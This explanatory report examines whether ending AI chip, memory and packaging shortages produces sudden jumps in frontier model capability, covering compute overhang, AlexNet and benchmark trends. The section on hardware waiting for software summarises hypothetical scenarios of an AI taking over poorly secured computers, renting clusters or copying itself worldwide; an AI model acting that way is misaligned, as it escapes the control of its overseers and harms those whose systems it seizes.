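# Whether resolving hardware bottlenecks produces sudden jumps in frontier AI capability

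## AI chips, training compute and the argument for a sudden jump

A hardware bottleneck is a shortage of a physical input, such as chips, memory or electricity, that limits how much computation AI developers can do, however much they have of everything else. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they would buy more chips if they could get them. Some people expect that when such a shortage ends, frontier models (the most capable in existence) will improve in a sudden jump instead of at their usual pace. Others think the extra hardware will arrive too gradually, or help too slowly, to visibly break the trend.

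### Chips and clusters

An AI chip is a processor designed to do very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Prominent examples include Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia's chips are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because they descend from chips for computer graphics. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and engineers rate a chip by how many it performs per second. Compute is the total amount of calculation that someone does or could do.

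AI chips differ so much in speed that analysts often convert them into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, which cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s.

One chip is far too slow to train a frontier model, so developers link tens or hundreds of thousands of them in a data center to work on the same problem. This arrangement is called a cluster. A chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, so 100,000 of them need about 100 megawatts, not including cooling.

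### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training sets these weights in two main stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes.

In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. By 2025 the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take about a month on 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is roughly an H100's speed in practice. With twice as many chips, the developer could finish in two weeks or spend the same month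 on a run twice as large.

Post-training then refines the model. Its most important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good attempts and penalizes bad ones. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, so nobody has to grade the attempts by hand. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in both stages.

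Running a finished model, called inference, strains the hardware differently from training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The rack first processes the user's whole request in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and must fetch the weights from memory again for each token. The weights fill 500 gigabytes and the memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so each fetch takes about 0.9 milliseconds, which adds up to about 0.9 seconds for a 1,000-token answer. Providers handle requests in large batches because hundreds of users can share each fetch. Even so, the arithmetic units spend much of this phase waiting for data, so a shortage of fast memory limits a company's inference capacity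 whatever the nominal speed of its chips.

After a training run ends, inference still needs chips for as long as people use the model. The amount of compute used for inference also affects how capable a model is in practice, since "reasoning" models do better when they can work on a problem for longer. Developers need chips for experiments too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research and development takes the bulk of what AI companies spend on compute.

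Developers expect more compute to improve capability mainly because it has done so before. More compute lets them train larger models on more data, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes the resulting improvement as consistent. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result, by a factor of two to six each year according to an estimate cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scores higher on a range of benchmarks. Researchers combine training compute and algorithmic progress in one measure, effective compute, which is the amount of compute an older method would have needed for the same result. So a large improvement from one model to the next doesn't prove that the developer got more chips.

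### What has been scarce

A finished AI chip is an assembly of parts, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the three that matter most for supply:

- Logic dies do the arithmetic. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all of those that go into leading AI chips.
- High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, stores data such as the model's weights and feeds it to the logic at high speed. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it.
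- Advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC sets logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

Packaging was the bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the bottleneck. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the memory bottleneck should continue through 2027, and in September Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned that 2027 could be worse than 2026, as Fan reported in *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply* (2026).

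Advanced logic has been easier to get than packaging or high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's packaging and HBM in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone and PC makers, but there were few other buyers to outbid for packaging and HBM.

Finished chips sit in warehouses until there are buildings to house them and enough electricity to run them. The slowest part of the supply chain therefore limits how fast total supply can grow. When one shortage ends, another may take its place, so an announcement that a shortage is over doesn't necessarily mean that total supply will jump.

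A shortage of computing capacity affected ordinary users in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their limits faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began shutting down its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold, though the demand figure rests on rough proxies.

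### The argument

The idea of a jump comes largely from a debate over whether to pause AI development. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes the worry without endorsing it. In its hypothetical scenario, all progress in AI capabilities is banned for five years, and then the ban is completely repealed. Chipmakers would keep improving their products during the ban, so developers could train with far more compute afterward than before, and there might be "extremely rapid growth, or perhaps a discontinuity".

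A shortage differs from a ban in one obvious way: the hardware is the thing that is missing, so it can't pile up in the same manner. What can pile up is a backlog of unfilled orders, unspent money and ideas that researchers haven't been able to try at scale. With that change, the argument has four premises:

1. A shortage leaves potential that developers can use later.
2. The shortage ends suddenly, at least for some developers.
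3. Extra compute turns quickly into a large gain in capability.
4. The developers who get the compute spend it on frontier development.

The conclusion is that the capability of the best models jumps above its trend, perhaps before anyone has evaluated the new models. For this to happen, all four premises must hold for the same developer at about the same time. Each premise is plausible but not obviously true.

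In a LessWrong discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, the post's author and a commenter disagreed about whether a hardware shortage stores up potential for a sudden jump. The author took the shortage as strong evidence that a pause would not remove the remaining bottlenecks and so would not cause a sharp jump. The commenter thought it should be evidence of a spike. In the commenter's example, development stops for three years while Nvidia releases three generations of graphics card, each four times as good as the last, so a billion dollars then buys 64 times as much. Those assumed gains look generous. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, which gives a factor of 2.3 over three years. To reach 64, a developer would also need much more money than it had before the pause.

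A shortage of compute can end suddenly for one company even while the world's supply grows smoothly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so each had room to grow faster than the total. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A few months earlier, Anthropic's entire stock was probably a million H100-equivalents or somewhat more. A whole industry can also swing from shortage to surplus, and in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) points to the risk of future overcapacity in memory chips.

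AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* offers two simplified models of how quickly compute turns into capability. In one, progress has an underlying curve, and a developer that resumes after a halt catches up with it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year halt delays it by one year. The author thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where. One reason to doubt full catch-up is that developers learn by doing. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better for a company that did one of 10²⁷ FLOP the year before, though nobody knows how much better.

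New hardware doesn't have to be used to train new models. A company with customers waiting may use it for inference. Meta uses many of its chips to select advertisements and posts for its social networks, and Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Training compute can also rise quickly without new hardware, if a developer gives training a larger share of the chips it already has. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that this could keep a developer's training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if its total stock of chips grows more slowly.

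### Why the answer matters

Forecasters often extend a trend drawn through past models. Since compute correlates strongly with capability, a shortage should bend that trend downward. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay in a newsletter on AI, includes a guess that the current shortage may slow progress in capabilities but won't stop it. Forecasters who extend the slow years will predict too little progress if the end of a shortage brings a jump, while those who add a rebound will predict too much if the lost time is never made up.

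A company that tests its models for dangerous abilities on a fixed schedule, or only before a public release, is assuming that those abilities won't change much between tests. Changes in hardware can make that assumption wrong, but so can other changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, a skill at which models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step.

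The question matters to governments partly because their own decisions affect access to compute. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and has both tightened and loosened the rules. Several governments impose requirements on models whose training compute exceeds a set threshold. A government might also consider a pause, but the possibility of a rebound is an argument against one. As *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains, fast catch-up would leave safety researchers less time with the most advanced models and society less time to get used to each new level of ability. If catch-up were certain, it might be better not to pause, and to hope that scarce compute keeps progress smooth.

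AI Impacts asks how much better it is to have two years' worth of progress over two years than to have none for two years and then all of it at once. Both paths end at the same capability, but the gradual one gives governments, standard-setters and auditors intermediate models to work with.

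## What compute overhang means

People who expect a sudden jump often say that there is a "compute overhang", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. The phrase, along with its older variant "hardware overhang", covers at least three situations:

- Enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI system exists before anyone has written the software. Once the software works, a large number of copies can run immediately.
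- Developers could quickly train with far more compute than they do now, if they wanted to and governments allowed it.
- Developers can't get the hardware they want, and demand builds up until supply recovers.

The argument that capability will jump after a hardware shortage rests on pent-up demand. Most writing on overhang is about hardware that is available before the software to exploit it, or about developers holding back, so its conclusions don't automatically apply to shortages.

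### Hardware waiting for software

The idea goes back at least to December 2008, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about a "hardware overhang" in the blog post *Hard Takeoff*. Processors then ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky thought computers were so much more advanced than AI theory that getting the theory right could produce "a huge, discontinuous jolt".

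In one of the post's scenarios, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make the changes it plans for itself. It then takes over poorly secured computers on the internet or rents a bigger cluster. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might speed up its self-improvement only tenfold, which would still cut the fifty years to five.

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg turned the idea into an argument about timing. By "singularity" they meant an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress accelerates. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarizes the argument, which compares two possible worlds.

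If hardware is what limits AI, the first human-level system will appear as soon as somebody can afford the machine to run it, probably one of the largest computers of its day. Little computing power will be left over for more copies, so the intelligence explosion can go no faster than hardware grows. If software is the limit, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing algorithm. Suppose they find it twenty years after the hardware was good enough, and the price of computing has halved every two years. They can then run about a thousand copies for what one would have cost at the start. Sandberg concluded that an early singularity should be fairly gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth one.

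The most quoted definition of compute overhang comes from AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), which describes a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time developers have the software. It also describes the alternative, in which the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, and powerful AI stays rare for a while. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had written about a "computing overhang" earlier, in 2012. Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term again in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), where AIs copy themselves across the world's cheap computers and soon outnumber people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, brought the idea to a much larger audience. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a later chapter, Bostrom expected faster hardware progress to mean more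 overhang and so a faster intelligence explosion.

In *Superintelligence 6*, a participant in the same reading group objected by asking why a project would get all the way to human-level AI without already using a lot of hardware, if hardware is cheap and helpful. Another participant suggested that the right method might not work at all until it suddenly does. In that case, the method would cause the jump, and the spare hardware would only make it bigger. The history of language models supports the objection, because developers bought chips by the hundred thousand to improve mediocre software rather than waiting for it to reach human level.

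One version of hardware overhang still holds, because training a model takes much more hardware than running one copy of it. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run millions of copies at once. Rough arithmetic gives a similar result. A cluster that trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days processes about 3.5 million tokens a second. Generating a token takes about a third as much calculation as training on one, so the same cluster could generate around 10 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies at ten tokens a second each. A real cluster would manage less, because its processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory during generation.

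A reader of AI Impacts pointed out that this mismatch grows with the size of the model. Because developers also give a model three times larger about three times as much data, it takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. So the cluster that trains the larger model can run about three times as many copies of it as the smaller model's cluster can run of the smaller model.

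This overhang is about how many copies of a new model can run, and how soon. It may greatly change a powerful model's effects, but it doesn't make the model itself more capable.

### Room to train with more compute

*Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 AI Impacts essay by Zach Stein-Perlman, uses "overhang" differently. It defines the size of an overhang as how far leading developers could raise the abilities of their systems in a short time, mainly by training with more compute, if they wanted to and no rule stopped them. Stein-Perlman suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. If a developer's largest training run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP and its next could use 10²⁷ within a few months, the overhang is one order of magnitude.

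One way to estimate the gap is to compare the largest clusters with what the largest training runs needed, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) does. The rated speed a run needs is its total compute divided by its duration, then divided by about 0.4 because chips in practice reach only about 40% of their rated speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days needs a cluster rated at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A developer with a cluster rated at 3 × 10²⁰ could train with ten times as much compute in the same time.

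A developer with ten times the chips its last training run needed may be using the other nine tenths to serve customers or run experiments, and would have to give up some of that work to use them for training. "If they wanted to" therefore includes being willing to make that tradeoff. If customers are using all of its chips, the developer has an overhang in theory but may never choose to use it.

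Stein-Perlman was thinking about pauses and caps on training, and the term is still usually used in that context. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), for example, models a developer whose compute keeps growing during a pause, so that it restarts with more than it had when it stopped.

### Whether to drop the term

In the LessWrong post *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman said people should probably stop using the term and reported seeing researchers define it in several ways. Friends whom Stein-Perlman asked about "hardware overhang" also gave different definitions. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which Stein-Perlman considered a useless concept. Very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim means nothing unless the methods are specified.

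Algorithmic progress may cut the training compute needed for a given ability tenfold or more each year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, though the estimates are very uncertain. Suppose a cluster has a tenth of the compute that today's methods would need for some ability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the cluster will be big enough in about two years without any new chips. If it falls tenfold a year, that will take one year.

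LessWrong's reference page *Computing Overhang* defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Its example, from a 2010 report to the US president, is a standard production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

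One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post wanted to keep the concept. The commenter thought it was important to be able to discuss the chance that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) is only one or a few easy insights away, using much less compute than the largest training runs to date. The commenter proposed splitting the term in two. There is a pre-AGI overhang if researchers could find an algorithm that gets to AGI before they have scaled training as far as they can. Post-AGI overhang is how much more intelligence the first AGI could get from the same compute by improving its own algorithms.

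Another commenter listed seven things the word might refer to, including the chance that a couple of hackers in a garage make a breakthrough and the chance that controls on compute can change the course of research. The list lends some support to Stein-Perlman's advice, since evidence about one meaning may be irrelevant to another. Stein-Perlman's fallback was to use a single definition: there is a compute overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This definition is the most useful for questions about frontier models because it concerns what a particular developer could do, and the world's total stock of chips matters much less if most of them belong to someone else.

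### AlexNet

The best-known case of AI benefiting from hardware built for something else is AlexNet, a neural network for recognizing images. It was made possible by ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures released in 2009. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, later said that before it "people did not believe in data". Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how little attention ImageNet got at first.

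In the annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, programs had to label pictures, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* records an error rate of 28.2% for the best program in 2010. The best in 2011 had an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, which had an error rate of 16.4%, while every other team was still above 25%.

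The best error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by 2.4 percentage points one year and by 9.4 the next, when AlexNet won. At the earlier pace, the second drop would have taken almost four years, which puts AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives the same three-year figure, but also calculates a jump of four years using the logarithm of the error rate and six using its reciprocal. The last two measures are probably fairer, since cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is much harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. All three figures are shaky because the trend is based on just two contests, but the gain was clearly much larger than the previous year's.

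The Toronto team behind AlexNet had an advantage in its deep convolutional network, a kind that looks for the same small patterns all over an image, and in software that ran the network efficiently on gaming cards. Access to hardware can't explain why AlexNet beat its rivals. The team trained it in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards for playing video games. Nvidia had sold the GTX 580 since 2010 for about $500, so any other team in the contest could have bought a pair. Data can't explain the win either, since all the teams had the same pictures.

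But convolutional networks were not new either. Yann LeCun and colleagues had published one, LeNet, in 1998. *A path to AI* (2017) argues that learning algorithms from the 1970s and 1980s gave impressive results only once researchers had very large training sets and suitable processors. On this view, the algorithms existed before the hardware they needed. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) adds that an idea can win because it happens to suit existing hardware, as neural networks suited processors built for games.

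Both accounts seem right, for different periods. Neural networks waited decades for cheap parallel processors and large datasets, and then the processors were in gamers' computers for a few years before anyone used them effectively for neural networks. It makes little sense to credit hardware with a share of the nine points, such as half, because the cards were useful in the contest only with the network, and training the network without them would have been impractically slow.

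AlexNet is a fair example of hardware being available before the software that could make use of it, except that the Toronto team used the hardware to train a better system, not to run many copies of one. It is an even better example of room to scale up training, since the record-setting run used two gaming cards and a well-funded laboratory could have bought hundreds. But AlexNet is not evidence about what happens after a shortage, because gaming cards were on sale the whole time.

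### From overhang to crunch

Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, applied the idea of an overhang to the whole AI industry in May 2026. He compared the AI boom with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. AI companies could also grow very fast because they could build on what already existed. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. Chip plants could switch from other products to AI chips, huge quantities of text were available for training, and most office work already happened on computers.

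Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, but another figure in the same essay, a doubling every seven months, implies only about 170-fold growth by May 2026. Either way, demand grew faster than supply, largely because of agents, AI systems that work through long tasks on their own. A software engineer running several agents can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

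The change is clearest in the rental price of H100s. Rents for these four-year-old chips had been falling, as expected for aging equipment, but then began to rise sharply because customers couldn't get enough new chips. Newman also cites an analyst's forecast that AI would take most of the world's production capacity for DRAM, the main type of memory chip, in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

If that is right, much of the slack that allowed such fast growth is disappearing. Converting an existing plant is much quicker than building one, so total supply is less able to rise suddenly when there is less left to convert. Memory seems closer to running out of capacity to convert than logic, where AI took only a small share in 2025. Newman thinks the overhang may run out over the next few years and AI may by then be speeding up its own development.

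### Why a shortage is a different case

A hardware overhang exists when developers could train with more compute but, for whatever reason, don't. It requires chips that nobody is using, or that their owners could easily divert to AI. A shortage does not build up an overhang, because the chips are already in use and developers who want more compute for training can't get it. This is why even old chips are expensive in a shortage. The room to scale up training also shrinks.

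Stein-Perlman's essay for AI Impacts gives raising the cost of compute as an example of something that slows progress without creating an overhang, and a shortage raises that cost. Stein-Perlman briefly mentions that a sudden increase in funding or fall in the cost of compute could let developers scale up quickly, but leaves this possibility out because it is unrelated to a pause. The end of a shortage is such a case, so the arguments about pauses don't settle whether it would cause a sudden jump in capability.

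That leaves the backlog of money, orders and untried ideas. The money matters least, because if factories can't make more chips, developers with an extra $10 billion will mostly bid up the price. Some developers apparently wish they had spent more, and sooner. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that several frontier developers feared they had spent too little on compute or had failed to secure chips, energy and data center leases.

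Suppliers need time to fill a backlog of orders, even after they raise output. Suppose customers are waiting for a million chips, and a manufacturer raises its output from 50,000 a month to 100,000. Clearing the backlog will still take ten months, even if nobody places another order. Each customer's stock of chips grows faster than before, but it jumps only if that customer gets a very large delivery ahead of the others.

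Ideas are more promising, since researchers can store them at no cost. A team may have several methods that worked in small experiments but that it couldn't try in a large training run. When the chips arrive, it can try all these methods at once, and the improvements may add up. But some will fail at scale, and a shortage also limits the small experiments that produce good ideas. The shortage could leave researchers with many proposals but little reason to trust most of them.

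The rule that chips don't sit idle may have one exception. The commentator kakashiii111, in *Compute Shortage, Overbooked Components*, claims that "lots and lots" of GPUs are sitting unused until their data centers are ready. This is an impression, not a count, but it's plausible because buildings and power connections take so long. Such chips are the nearest thing to a true hardware overhang that a shortage can produce, because the software to use them already exists. Their owners could start using a great many of them within weeks of the power coming on, and have good reason to hurry, since unused chips earn nothing and newer ones keep coming out.

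## What counts as a sudden jump

New models are usually better than old ones, so a better model that comes out after a shortage isn't necessarily a jump. It has to be better than the existing trend would have led people to expect by that date. The excess is easiest to understand as time. Take the distance between the model's score and the trend line on its release date, then divide by how fast the line rises:

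jump in years = (score − trend) ÷ (points gained per year)

Suppose the best models have been gaining 15 points a year on some scale, and a new one scores 6 points above that trend. The jump is worth 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4 years of progress, so the model arrived about five months early.

The calculation only works on a scale that covers models released over several years. Two widely used scales are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon.

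### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) is useful for only a year or two, because every model scores near zero at first and the best ones soon score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI now publishes a version of it as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

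Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The formula for the expected score is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known results, which in the original version were 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the fairly steady rise in scores over time isn't built into the method. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the scale is set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

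Epoch AI used data from September 2026 to fit one trend line to the record-setting models since the first reasoning models and another to their non-reasoning predecessors. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the older one by 6. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, scored 142.7. That is 8.4 points above the older line, or about 16 months of progress at the older rate, but only 1.7 points above the reasoning line, or six weeks at the newer rate. When o1 came out, it could be compared only with the older trend, but in hindsight it looks like an ordinary early model in a faster series.

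Scores also vary around the trend line. Epoch AI gives a range that should contain the score of the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. For early December 2026, the trend line is at 168.8 and the top of the range is 175.0, so a model would have to be about five months ahead of the trend before chance was an unlikely explanation. Jumps of a month or two could be quite common and still be undetectable in the index.

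### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the nonprofit then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

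A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that this doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, so a jump can be measured in doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the long-run doubling time at 196 days. If the trend predicts a horizon of four hours and a new model reaches eight, the model is one doubling ahead, or a little over six months. But the error bars have historically been about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction. A single model's time horizon, like its ECI score, therefore can't reliably show a jump of a few months.

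The two measures mostly agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. But both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Steps, slopes and whose jump it is

A one-off step raises capability once, after which it grows at the same rate as before. A change of slope raises the growth rate, so the gap with the old trend keeps widening. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, one large delivery of chips should produce a step, while permanently faster growth in compute should produce a steeper slope.

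Reasoning models brought both a one-time step up and a faster pace of improvement. On Epoch AI's fitted lines, they started 4.7 points above the older trend, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. The gap then grew by 7.8 points a year, so after about seven months the faster pace had contributed more to it than the initial step.

A step is hard to tell from a steeper slope soon after the event, because both fit the first few releases. Ho and colleagues tested one detection method on simulated data. It usually caught a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed, so an alarm is little more than a reason to look closer. Whether a change looks like a step can also depend on the success rate used to measure the time horizon. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a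 LessWrong post, thought the 80% time horizon showed a burst of progress followed by a return to the earlier slope, which would make it a step.

One company's models can improve suddenly without advancing the frontier. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 on the ECI in April 2025, and its Muse Spark scored 152.6 a year later. At the frontier's pace, that gain would have taken 17 months. But GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 158.6, so Meta was catching up with existing models. A lasting speedup at a leading company, however, should eventually raise the frontier. In November 2026, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to a summary by the website Globaia.

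A jump in what people do with AI can also come well after the jump in its abilities. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced in April that the model could find such flaws by itself, and selected partners were already using it by then. The June figure depended on how many people were searching and how long they took to report what they found.

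New hardware could cause a similar surge without a new model. If a provider gets more chips for inference and lifts its usage limits, customers will use the same system more, but its capability will not have jumped.

### How measurements create and hide jumps

Saturation is the most obvious problem. Once the best models score close to 100%, a much better one can score only slightly higher, so the benchmark hides the jump. METR's time horizons become imprecise instead, because to find a model's limit METR needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Its point on the chart was well above the trend, but METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, which is a range of 3.7 doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run pace.

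METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would help, but *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, another LessWrong post, argues that the difficulty of building them and timing people on them grows exponentially. Choices in the analysis matter less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10% to 15%, equivalent to four to seven weeks of progress.

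The same improvement can look modest on one benchmark and dramatic on another. Epoch AI rates WeirdML and ARC-AGI as equally difficult on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply as models improve. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Combining benchmarks reduces this problem, but the result still depends on which benchmarks are included. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress with reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, though its data went back only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The other three lean toward mathematics and programming, which developers had deliberately targeted. A single score also hides differences in what models are good at, so *A four-axis Bayesian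 Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces it with four scores.

Gaps between releases can make steady progress look like a jump. If a company's models improve steadily by 14 points a year but it releases only one a year, the public sees the whole 14-point gain at once. Long gaps do happen at the frontier, where GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year. Comparing a new model with the trend instead of the previous record mostly solves this problem. It is harder to detect a real jump that a company releases in stages, because outsiders could see only smooth progress.

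A model's first ECI score is also provisional. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think this leads their method to overestimate how hard those benchmarks are. The program recalculates everything as more results come in, so an apparent jump may shrink.

### Scales without a natural unit

A more basic objection is that nobody knows what a unit of AI capability is, whereas a kilogram is the same amount of mass whatever you add it to. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 10-point ECI gain should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. But that equal spacing comes from the S-shaped formula, and a somewhat different curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

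Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, but those hours aren't units of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If hours measured ability directly, that one update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, the same update is 1.3 doublings, which seems much more reasonable, but the data don't prove that the logarithmic scale is the right one.

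Measuring jumps in months avoids part of the objection. If Epoch AI doubled every score, the distance above the trend and the slope would both double, and the answer in months would stay the same. Stretching some parts of the scale more than others would change the answer, but not by much for a small jump, since a gentle curve is almost straight over six points. Large jumps are affected more, which is why the estimates of AlexNet's lead ranged from three to six years. So if the trend is good, "five months early" is a fairly safe statement, while "ten years early" depends on an assumption about the scale. Measuring in months also doesn't show what a model can do that earlier ones couldn't.

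### Jumps in other technologies

In a study for AI Impacts, Grace (2020) looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, such as the span of bridges, the power of explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Grace extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential, then calculated how many years of ordinary progress each new record equalled.

Ten events were each worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate and clearly stood out from the earlier trend. Five more clearly stood out but were worth 10 to 100 years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were so unclear that Grace didn't consider them remarkable.

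Nuclear weapons are the starkest case. Over the previous thousand years or so, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is more instructive because the underlying technology improved gradually. Planes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. The first one that could was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, so the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped. A newspaper had suspended its prize for the flight during the First World War, so there was a backlog of sorts. Still, the size of the jump came from the planes' speed, which could not affect the record until they had the range to make the crossing.

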